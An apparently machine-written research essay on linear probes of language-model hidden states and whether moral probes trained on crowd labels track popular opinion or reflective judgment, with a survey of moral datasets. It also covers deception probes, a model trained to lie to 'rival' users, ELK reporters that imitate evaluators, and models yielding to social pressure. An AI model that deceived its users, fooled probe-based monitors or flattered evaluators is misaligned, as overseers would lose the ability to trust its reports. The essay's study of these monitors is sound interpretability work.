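# Probe designs that separate popular moral opinion from reflective moral judgment in language models

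## What a probe reads, and the two moral concepts at issue

A language model predicts text by turning each word into a long list of numbers and transforming those lists layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether an act is wrong. Moral probes might let researchers see how a model classifies an act without having to trust its written answer, and might also help them change that classification.

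Both uses depend on which concept the probe reads. The first concept is what most people would call wrong if asked, and the second is what people would judge wrong once they knew the facts and had thought the matter through. The two agree on theft and murder but differ on some ordinary cases.

### Hidden states and linear probes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, the model holds a vector for each token. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, call this vector the hidden state; other authors call it an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download and inspect, each vector has 8,192 coordinates. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes on these vectors at every layer in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. A direction is another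 vector in the same space, and a probe measures how far along it a sentence lies.

Suppose a researcher has a thousand short descriptions of acts, each with a label: 1 for wrong, 0 for acceptable. She runs every description through the model and saves the hidden state h from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the whole text. She then fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until p is near 1 for the descriptions with label 1 and near 0 for the rest. The fitted w is the probe's direction. She then scores descriptions she did not use for fitting, and usually repeats the process at other layers to see where the probe does best.

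Only the labels tie w to morality. With labels for sentence length, the same method would produce a length probe. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for example, fits one probe for each of six moral themes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) at each of 16 layers, which makes 96 directions per model. Its labels distinguish sentences about a theme (positive) from neutral counterparts (negative), rather than right from wrong. A high score on the fairness probe therefore means that a text touches on fairness, whether or not anyone in it acted fairly.

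The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC depends heavily on how unfamiliar the test sentences are. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes for deception on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On new examples in the training format, three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000. On role-play dialogues, where the lie was in the reply rather than the instructions, the best probe reached 0.706. A perfect score on held-out sentences of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads the concept its builders intended.

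A second way to get a direction, the difference of means, needs no fitting. The researcher averages the hidden states of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed it because of a weakness in logistic regression, the fitting procedure above. In simplified form, let each hidden state be yθ + fφ, where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, θ is the direction that carries truth, and f is the strength of an unrelated feature that lies along φ. If f varies independently of truth, it averages out, and the difference of means is 2θ, which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression can tilt w away from φ, because variation in f then disturbs the scores less. Unless θ and φ are at right angles, the tilted w separates the sentences better but no longer points along θ.

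The tilt does little harm when a researcher only wants to read a concept, but it matters when they want to intervene. Ablation removes a direction v of length one by changing the hidden state h to h − (v·h)v. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which gives h + αv. In either case, the model continues from the changed hidden state, and the researcher checks whether its answers change. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that w can serve either as a classifier or as a vector to add to the hidden state, which is a large part of the appeal of linear probes.

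The direction that reads a concept best is often a poor one for steering the model. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions were about as accurate as the alternatives and more closely involved in producing the model's outputs. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In their deception tests on familiar material, the difference-of-means direction at double strength moved the model's answer to "was the assistant deceptive?" by about one and a half times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The logistic-regression direction moved it by about an eighth of that gap. On unfamiliar material, steering that shifted this answer hardly changed how deceptively the model behaved. A direction can therefore "work" in at least three separate senses: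 it can sort sentences, change what the model reports about them, or change how the model behaves.

### Popular opinion and reflective judgment

Philosophers have long drawn a distinction that fits this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that some group actually endorses, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. It compares this to the difference between what people regard as food and what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

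Popular moral opinion here means what most people would say is right or wrong when asked. Reflective moral judgment means what people would judge right or wrong after informed, careful and consistent thought. This is a weaker concept than the encyclopedia's normative sense, because it does not assume that every rational person would reach the same judgments. Both concepts concern what people think or would think, and someone can find them useful without deciding whether there are moral facts beyond that.

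The classic account of what counts as careful thought is in the philosopher John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls began by defining "competent moral judges", the people whose judgments deserve attention. They have at least normal intelligence and know the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, stay open to new ones, take account of their own prejudices, and can appreciate the interests at stake through experience or imagination. Rawls deliberately left the judges' conclusions out of the definition. If competent judges were defined as people who accept the right principles, their agreement could never count as evidence for those principles.

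He then listed the conditions that make such a person's judgment a considered one. The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one. The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides. The judge feels sure of the verdict, and competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times. The judge does not reach the verdict by deliberately applying an ethical theory, because Rawls wanted to use such verdicts to test theories.

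Some of the conditions on this list fit poorly with present-day datasets. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, but the moral benchmarks that language-model researchers use consist largely of them. A moral philosopher who consults her favourite theory before answering would also fail his last condition. More importantly, the list doesn't require a special class of person. The same shopkeeper can voice popular opinion when in a hurry and a considered judgment a few days later, after hearing both sides.

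Considered judgments can still be mistaken. Rawls observed that people often blame others for character traits that those others could not have changed even if they had wanted to, and that many withdraw the blame once someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they also accept. He later developed this process into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which makes the judgments a person starts with more consistent, from a wide one, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. It calls the wide version impossibly demanding in its pure form. Different people may also arrive at different equilibria.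 Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, answers this objection by comparing rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, but that helps only where one equilibrium is clearly better supported. On some questions there may be no single reflective verdict for a probe to read, and any label meant to record one is a stand-in.

### An everyday case

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, describe a case where a first reaction and a more careful verdict differ. Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but when she returns, her son is still standing where she left him.

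When 196 people each read one of the two stories, those who read about Anna judged the mother more harshly than those who read about Beth. The gap was moderate for wrongness and blame and large for punishment. Of another 95 people who read both stories, 87% blamed Anna and Beth equally and 89% called their actions equally wrong.

A follow-up experiment suggests why. People who knew that the child had died estimated the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who knew that he was safe, and the higher estimate made Anna seem more negligent. Both women took the same risk when they left the room, so people judge Anna more harshly partly because of an error that comparing the two cases helps them avoid.

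Both groups came from the same online pool of paid participants, so the verdict changed because of the way of asking rather than the kind of respondent. Reading two stories side by side is a limited form of reflection, and it did not bring agreement on everything, since only 64% gave the two women the same punishment. But Kneer and Machery note that in ordinary life people seldom compare an accident with the version in which nothing happened. Someone who collects labels one story at a time will get the harsher view of Anna.

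### Three things a moral direction might encode

A direction that separates "wrong" sentences from "acceptable" ones might encode what most people would say about them, what people would endorse on reflection, or whatever drives the model's own verdicts, which need not match either. The first two possibilities concern what the direction represents, and the third concerns its role in the model. A direction could follow popular opinion closely and still have almost no effect on the model's answers.

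The earliest moral direction in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, shows how easy it is to confuse these possibilities. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) collected vectors from the model BERT for questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed the direction along which the vectors varied most. Positions along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. This is good evidence of a link with popular opinion, and Schramowski and colleagues said their aim was descriptive.

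"Eating meat" scored −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the online respondents put it at 0.8 and the students at 0.0. Other scores suggest that the direction was inaccurate in places, not that BERT had absorbed the philosophical case for vegetarianism. Plain "eating" and "helping old people" both scored only 0.1, while humans rated both at 0.9. A single disagreement with popular opinion is not evidence of reflective judgment. Such evidence requires many cases, chosen in advance, on which popular opinion and careful thought are known to differ.

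Finding a direction does not show that it drives a model's verdicts, because a model may make little use of information it clearly represents. Liga and colleagues found that models can tell a moral question from one of prudence or manners. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, 14 models favoured the human annotators' answer on 81 to 92% of prompts. In eight of these models, they then removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better of two acts fell by only 2 to 11%. That direction marks the topic of a sentence, so the result does not carry over directly to a direction for right and wrong.

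The model's verdicts may also depend substantially on something other than either moral concept. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports how nine models responded to social pressure. On factual questions, they followed a nudge towards the benchmark answer 40.2% of the time and a nudge away from it 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were nearly equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%, although a verdict firmly anchored in popular opinion or reflective judgment ought to give way more readily in one direction, at least where the benchmark agrees with that anchor.

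When someone monitors a model with a probe, the difference determines which acts the probe flags. A probe for popular opinion flags acts that would strike most people as wrong, but misses practices that most people accept but would reject on reflection. The stakes are higher when someone edits the model. If developers steered it towards popular opinion, mistaking that for reflective judgment, it would become more conventional and judge Anna more harshly than Beth. If they ablated a direction that the model barely uses, its verdicts would hardly change, but they would believe they had altered its values.

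Schramowski and colleagues used their direction to filter the words that another model, GPT-2, could choose next. The share of test prompts that produced at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. Most people and careful thinkers both object to abuse, so the filter could reduce toxicity whichever concept it followed. It would also have penalized a sentence about eating meat, which most of the online respondents thought acceptable.

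## Why a probe trained on annotators' labels learns the annotators' concept

Researchers can fit a probe using only texts and the labels annotators gave them, without defining wrongness. In a LessWrong post about finding concepts inside models, Kaarel Hänni describes a supervised probe as a loss computed over pairs of inputs and labels, and contrasts it with searching for a feature by the relations a concept ought to satisfy. If the labels record popular moral opinion, a probe that matches them more closely also matches that opinion more closely.

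Fitting a probe to annotators' labels rewards agreement with the annotators, but the probe could still have found a different concept from theirs.

### What the loss rewards

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimize a quantity called cross-entropy. For one item it is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the probe's output and y is 1 if the annotator said "wrong" and 0 if not. Confident mistakes are expensive. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.99 costs 0.01 when the annotator said "wrong" and 4.6 when the annotator said "acceptable".

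If several annotators label the same text, or several texts have almost the same hidden state h, and annotators choose "wrong" for a share q of the labels, the average loss is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. Its slope with respect to the probe's output p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The best output is therefore P(annotator says "wrong" | h), the probability that an annotator who read a text with this hidden state would call the act wrong. If 70% of annotators condemn a white lie, the best output is 0.7 whether people would condemn or excuse the lie after careful thought, because the loss compares the output only with the annotators' labels.

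Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss is guaranteed to recover the true probability only when the procedure can choose among all possible predictors. Logistic regression is limited to sigmoid curves along one direction. In their example, items of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and items of the other class between −1 and 3. Both labels are equally likely throughout the overlap, so the correct output there is a constant 0.5, but logistic regression returns a sloping sigmoid. A linear probe therefore learns the best approximation to the annotators' response that its form and the hidden states allow, which may not be a good one.

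The probe's target also depends on how the researcher combines the labels. If five annotators each independently have a 60% chance of calling an act wrong, the majority will call it wrong 68% of the time. A probe trained on majority labels should therefore assign a higher probability to "wrong" for that act than a probe trained on individual labels, though both targets are facts about annotators.

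### A thousand items

Suppose the crowd verdict and the considered verdict agree on 900 of 1,000 descriptions of acts. Suppose also that one direction in the layer matches the crowd verdict exactly and another matches the considered verdict exactly. The first direction scores 100% against the crowd's labels, and the second scores 90%.

The difference in loss is larger than those percentages suggest. A probe along the crowd direction can bring its loss close to zero by becoming more confident. A probe along the reflective direction reaches its lowest loss when it gives each of its verdicts a probability of 0.9. That loss averages 0.325 per item, almost half the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Minimizing the loss therefore leads to the crowd direction, and adding another 10,000 items in the same proportions would not change that.

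Suppose the researcher drops the 100 divergence items, perhaps because they look like disputed cases that would add noise to the training data. Both directions then score 900 out of 900, so the labels give no reason to choose one over the other.

The result then depends on a side effect of the fitting procedure. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which favours features that show strongly in the hidden states. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and an act's crowd verdict moves the hidden state by an amount a along the first, while its considered verdict moves it by an amount b along the second. With only agreement items to fit, the penalized probe weights the two directions in the ratio a to b. On a divergence item the two contributions have opposite signs, so the score is proportional to a² − b², where a positive score favours the crowd's verdict. The probe therefore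 returns the crowd's verdict on all 100 of the items that the researcher dropped if a is even slightly larger than b, and the considered verdict on all of them if a is slightly smaller. Real hidden states are noisier and would make this switch less abrupt, but accuracy on the training items would be 100% either way.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the user then claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true bit is always the prescribed answer, so a probe that Jayabahu fitted on those trials could be detecting either one.

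On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation, then scored the probe fitted on ally trials as a detector of the true bit on those rival trials. Its AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. The same probe would score 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. When he fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, the AUROC was 1.000. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement, but a probe could clearly read the true bit from the model's activations.

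The ambiguity did not always resolve the same way. In two other models that had learned to give rivals one fixed answer, ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, under one set of instructions, two probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. These probes differed only in which version of the prompt Jayabahu used to collect their training examples. Perfect accuracy on agreement items, even held-out ones, therefore does not show which of two concepts a probe follows.

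### Random mistakes and shared ones

All labels contain some mistakes, but a classifier is often more accurate than the labels it was trained on, so one might hope that the probe would average out the crowd's mistakes. A "mistake" here is a departure from the considered verdict, since the same labels could record popular opinion perfectly.

For random slips the hope is justified. Suppose annotators aim at the considered verdict but give the opposite label with probability ε, whatever the act. Then

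P(label is "wrong" | h) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(considered verdict is "wrong" | h).

With ε = 0.1, probabilities of 0 and 1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The outputs move closer to 0.5, but their order stays the same and they cross 0.5 at the same place. With enough data, a probe ranks the acts as it would with clean labels.

This fails when ε depends on the act. People who read only about Anna, whose son drowned, judged her more harshly than others judged Beth, whose son was unharmed. If annotators condemn most acts that end badly through bad luck, ε is high for those acts and low for the rest. The text includes the bad ending, so the hidden state can encode it and the probe can learn it. Having more annotators read one story at a time would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it.

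*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of what strong models learn from the labels of weaker ones, compares the effects of a weak probe's mistakes and random mistakes. The researchers took a GPT-4-family model's hidden states on a set of science questions and fitted a weak probe to only some of the coordinates. They used it to label 13,000 more questions, then fitted a full probe to those labels using all the coordinates. The full probe could reproduce everything the weak one did, and it was hardly more accurate. It also agreed with the weak probe far more often than the weak probe was right, so it had copied many of the mistakes. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, at the same error rate, the full probe became much more accurate than its labels.

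They then randomly flipped some of the labels from a weak probe that used 300 coordinates. The full probe was about as accurate as the weak probe had been before the flips, so it removed the noise but kept the bias. We should expect the same from a moral probe whose annotators are sometimes careless and often share a prejudice.

In another test, with whole models rather than probes, the researchers wrote the weak model's answer into every question. The stronger models had previously closed about a fifth of the gap between the weak model and their own best performance, but now they closed only 0.2% of it on average. A moral probe is in a similar position if the hidden state already holds the crowd's answer in an easily readable form.

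The usual checks on data quality can miss systematic errors in annotators' labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels in different ways, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the corruption was random, the test understated the network's performance because it counted some correct answers as errors. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test could overstate its performance. Where the true pattern was weak, this happened even when agreement between annotators was above 0.8 on the kappa scale (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), a level many researchers in the field treated as safe.

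Reidsma and Carletta sensibly recommend looking for patterns in the items on which annotators disagree, but a bias that every annotator shares produces no disagreement. Held-out labels from the same crowd contain the same bias, so a probe that reproduces it is scored as accurate when tested against them.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

The same difficulty arises with questions of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge, and hope it will also answer truthfully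 when a thief has tampered with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person who watched the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled. If the human labels contain a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets the lower loss. Otherwise the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. These two cases correspond to the 1,000-item example with and without the divergence items.

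The parallel is imperfect, and the differences mostly make the moral case harder. The predictor must track tampering to forecast the video. A language model predicts text that people write, so it needs a good representation of what they say about lies and promises, but it has less need to represent what they would say after a week's thought. It may represent considered judgments too, since some of its training text records careful moral argument, but learning to predict text does not guarantee that it will.

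The reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe can also compute more than a linear probe can. They allow it to be a substantial network that could model a human observer by itself. They also discuss a reporter that uses the predictor's existing model of human behaviour, but treat that possibility as secondary. A linear probe can only work in this second way, because a weighted sum cannot simulate an annotator. It can at most read off a prediction of the annotator's answer that the language model has already made.

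Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about dealing with mistakes in the labels. They suggest penalizing only answers that a person confidently rejects, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result. The critic is well suited to moral questions, since hearing objections is part of careful thought. Counting only confident rejections helps less, because people can be quite sure of an unreflective verdict. Even if every mistake were removed, the annotators' concept and the intended one would still fit the labels equally well, which they consider the deeper problem.

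*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for each half of this argument. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable way during training, every "robustly capable" system will give the answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that cannot distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. A "robustly capable" system is one that behaves optimally under every change of circumstances. A linear probe on one layer is far too limited to meet that definition, so the first theorem does not rule out a crowd-trained probe that departs from the crowd.

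### Can such a probe recover only the annotators' concept?

Suppose the layer contains the reflective direction from the 1,000-item example but no crowd direction, and no other weighted sum of coordinates predicts the crowd's labels better than the reflective direction does. The best probe trained to match the crowd's labels would still give the considered verdict on all 1,000 items, and would agree with the crowd on 900.

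Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear learners that minimize squared error. The learner is trained on labels f + e, where f is the true target and e is the labeller's error. In their main case, the learner's error is A + ‖Pe‖², where A is the error it would have even with perfect labels and Pe is the part of e that it can express with its features. The learner inherits that part in full and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the learner's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on where the largest error lies.

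In the moral case, f is the considered verdict and e is the crowd verdict minus f, which is zero except on divergence items. What the probe learns depends on whether a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates can express e. Li and Cai also prove that, in general, no quantity of inputs and faulty labels is enough to determine whether a learner improves on its labeller without some information about the true target.

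Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) reached a similar result earlier in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In one of their examples, a learner inherits only part of its labeller's error. The labeller sees a signal mixed with noise, and its labels have an error of 0.4. A learner whose features include the clean signal fits those labels almost perfectly in training, yet has an error of only 0.16 on new items. A measure based on this theory also tracked performance in experiments with 52 language models. In some of these experiments, Xue and colleagues retrained the whole model, so the idea has some use outside the idealized case.

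*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that when a learner's features can express the true target exactly, the learner's error is lower than its labeller's by at least the misfit, which is the learner's error against the labels. In the 1,000-item example, the crowd's squared error against the considered verdict is 0.1 per item. If a probe fitted by squared error had a misfit of 0.06, its error against the considered verdict would be at most 0.04. Poor agreement with annotators would then be a good sign. But nobody can assume that a layer encodes reflective judgment exactly, and without that assumption a misfit of 0.06 may simply mean that the probe is bad.

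The method of finding the direction also affects which concept the probe learns. The difference of means, unlike logistic regression, does not minimize cross-entropy. In the earlier example of a layer with both directions, suppose we keep all 1,000 items and the crowd judges half the items in each group to be morally wrong. Because the two verdicts agree so often, the reflective feature keeps 80% of its strength in the difference of means. The score on a divergence item is then proportional to a² − 0.8b², where a is the strength of the crowd feature and b is the strength of the reflective feature. If the reflective feature is more than about 12% stronger, the probe's output matches the considered verdict on every divergence item, even though the crowd supplied all the labels and a perfect crowd direction was available. A very heavy penalty on the weights pushes logistic regression towards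 the same result.

How often this happens depends on what language models represent, and the closest evidence is about facts rather than morality. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they thought false was nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. A model can therefore represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". If it also represents popular and reflective moral verdicts separately, a probe could learn either one, and training it on crowd labels that include items where the two differ will normally make it learn the popular one.

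If a layer linearly encodes the crowd verdict and the training set includes a fair number of divergence items, where popular opinion and reflective judgment differ, a lightly penalized logistic regression will find a direction that follows the crowd, whatever else the layer contains. If either condition fails, the labels don't determine which concept the probe learns.

Accuracy against the crowd's labels often cannot show whether a probe tracks popular opinion or considered judgment. A probe that matches the crowd on 90% of the 1,000 items may be tracking considered judgment perfectly, or it may be tracking popular opinion imperfectly, with errors that could fall on any of the items. Someone has to check whether the 100 mismatches are the items on which popular opinion and considered judgment diverge, which requires a second set of labels from a source other than the crowd.

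## Whose judgments the moral datasets record

Researchers who train moral probes often take their labels from public datasets that other teams built to test whether a language model could predict people's moral judgments. Each label may record the verdict of five paid workers, hundreds of Reddit users or one person. The datasets also differ in what people were asked and in how the makers handled disagreement.

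### Items written to be uncontroversial

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Researchers have used it to train probes and to test label-free methods and ablations. Its "commonsense morality" part is closest to a plain question about right and wrong. It contains about 10,000 short scenarios and 11,000 long ones.

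English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote the short scenarios on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four of the five agreed. The researchers told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Workers judged only whether an act was *clearly* wrong, so a doubtful act gets the same label as a harmless one.

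The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers answer in comments and can upvote other people's comments. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes behind each verdict and kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also removed highly sexual or political posts.

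The other four parts are named after justice, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Mechanical Turk workers supplied these labels too, and some of the questions have little to do with the theory in the name, so the names are not evidence that the labels came from applying those theories or from careful thought. For utilitarianism, workers ranked two situations by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. For instance, being told of one's cancer on a birthday ranks above being told on a wedding day. The workers did not have to weigh one person's welfare against another's, and a probe trained on their labels learns to detect pleasantness. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the language model GPT-3 on the justice and deontology parts with a question about popular opinion, namely whether most people would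 believe a statement was reasonable.

ETHICS also has a "Hard Test" set, where "hard" means difficult for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the examples that two small language models got most badly wrong. An unusual idiom can make a small model misjudge a scenario that every human reader finds obvious.

To check for cultural bias, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from misunderstood idioms. This agreement is a good sign for a benchmark of shared values, but it also suggests that the dataset consists mostly of cases few people would dispute, which makes it poorly suited to finding differences between popular and considered verdicts.

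### Rules of thumb and Reddit votes

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected rules instead of verdicts on whole situations. They gave Mechanical Turk workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of everyday stories. The workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each, 292,000 in total, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", they wrote four rules, including that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK.

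Workers then labelled the rules and their actions, recording how good or bad the action was, whether it was legal, how much social pressure people would feel about it, and how many people would probably agree with the judgment. The last label makes Social Chemistry unusual, because it separates a worker's own judgment of an act from the worker's guess about other people's judgments. A probe trained on these guesses would target popular opinion directly, or at least workers' beliefs about it.

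The 292,000 rules have 365,000 sets of labels, so most rules carry the judgment of a single worker. Only 400 rules have labels from 50 people each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses those 400 to study whose views language models reflect, and notes that the public release leaves out the annotators' age, gender and income. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

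Other datasets preserve disagreement. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts on them from the Reddit forum that also supplied the long scenarios in ETHICS. They ignored upvotes and counted only comments that replied directly to the post, partly to make the judgments more independent. The dataset records each story's votes for five answers: the author is wrong, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the reader needs more information. The median story has eight votes, which gives only a rough idea of how opinion divides.

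Lourie and colleagues point out that a prediction of 0.5 can reflect either uncertainty about which verdict everyone will give or confidence that people will split evenly. They changed the last layer of their models to predict a range of possible vote shares, which separates the two cases. An ordinary probe with a single output cannot separate them, so a score near 0.5 is not enough to show that people disagree about an act.

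A second part of *Scruples* contains 10,000 pairs of actions. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought it worse to ask a mother and grandmother to quiet a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues first screened the workers with a method that rates people as more reliable the more they agree with others. This is a sensible way to guard against careless clicking, but it can also exclude careful workers with unusual opinions.

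The Commonsense Norm Bank is the largest of these collections, with about 1.7 million judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), who describe it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, pooled five existing datasets, including ETHICS, Social Chemistry and *Scruples*, to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions. The Norm Bank is much bigger than any of those datasets, but it mostly contains the same people's answers in a common format.

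*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also uses the Reddit forum for its Moral Dilemma Dataset. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept only comments that blamed the poster or cleared the poster of blame. Because language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the new version seemed to come from the forum. They kept the 7.2% of posts whose retellings passed as non-forum text all three times. The resulting dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma, each with the commenter's reasons. The retelling makes memorization less of a problem, but the commenters judged the original posts, and some of their verdicts may have depended on details that the retelling dropped.

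When Russo and colleagues asked language models for verdicts on these dilemmas, the best single models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The models matched human answers well where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap for the GPT models was about 34 points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A model's verdicts therefore do not simply copy public opinion, at least on contested cases. They may not be more reflective either, since this repetition could be a result of training.

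Reddit users often explain their verdicts, and some have clearly thought about the case. But they hear only one side, from a person with an interest in the outcome, and Rawls's competent judge would have listened to the other party too.

### What an agreement filter removes

Researchers usually have a good reason to drop items on which annotators disagree. If the aim is to test whether a model classifies kicking a dog as wrong, disputed items only make its score harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues state that ETHICS is not meant for moral dilemmas.

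The same filter makes it harder to separate popular from reflective judgment. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 items are divergence items. People are more likely to disagree about these, because some will already have thought the matter through. Say that 60% give the popular verdict on each divergence item, while 95% agree on each of the other 900. Five people chosen at random label every item, and the researcher keeps the items on which at least four agree.

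With these numbers, about 880 of the 900 agreement items remain, but only about 42 of the 100 divergence items. About a fifth of those 42 would be labeled with the minority's verdict simply because of which five people happened to vote. The rule for long ETHICS scenarios is much stricter. If 100 people voted independently on an item with a 60–40 split, the chance that 95 would agree is practically zero, so no divergence items of this kind would remain.

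Because of their instructions, writers also produce fewer items on which popular opinion and reflective judgment diverge. A writer asked to invent a clearly wrong act will write about stealing from a friend rather than about a hard question of loyalty. If no such items remain in the dataset, its labels fit popular opinion and reflective judgment equally well.

A filter for agreement does not remove one kind of divergence item: cases on which nearly everyone gives the same hasty verdict but would withdraw it after some thought. These items enter the dataset with the popular label. Stories that end badly through bad luck, like Anna's, might be examples. Such items would be ideal for testing a probe, but a dataset with only one set of labels does not show which ones they are.

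*Scruples* and the Moral Dilemma Dataset are more useful here because they show how the votes divided. ETHICS separately includes about 1,000 Reddit posts on which agreement was between 40% and 60%, but these have no verdict labels. A divided vote is only a hint that popular opinion and reflective judgment differ. People may be split because some have reflected and others have not, or they may have reflected equally and still disagree, in which case there may be no considered verdict to find.

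### How the question changes the answer

The same person may label the same item differently when the question changes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*. They wrote rules for four kinds of material, including a dress code for photographs of clothing and a housing rule against aggressive dogs. One group of participants never saw the rule and said only whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. The researchers then counted a dog with that feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged whether each dog broke it.

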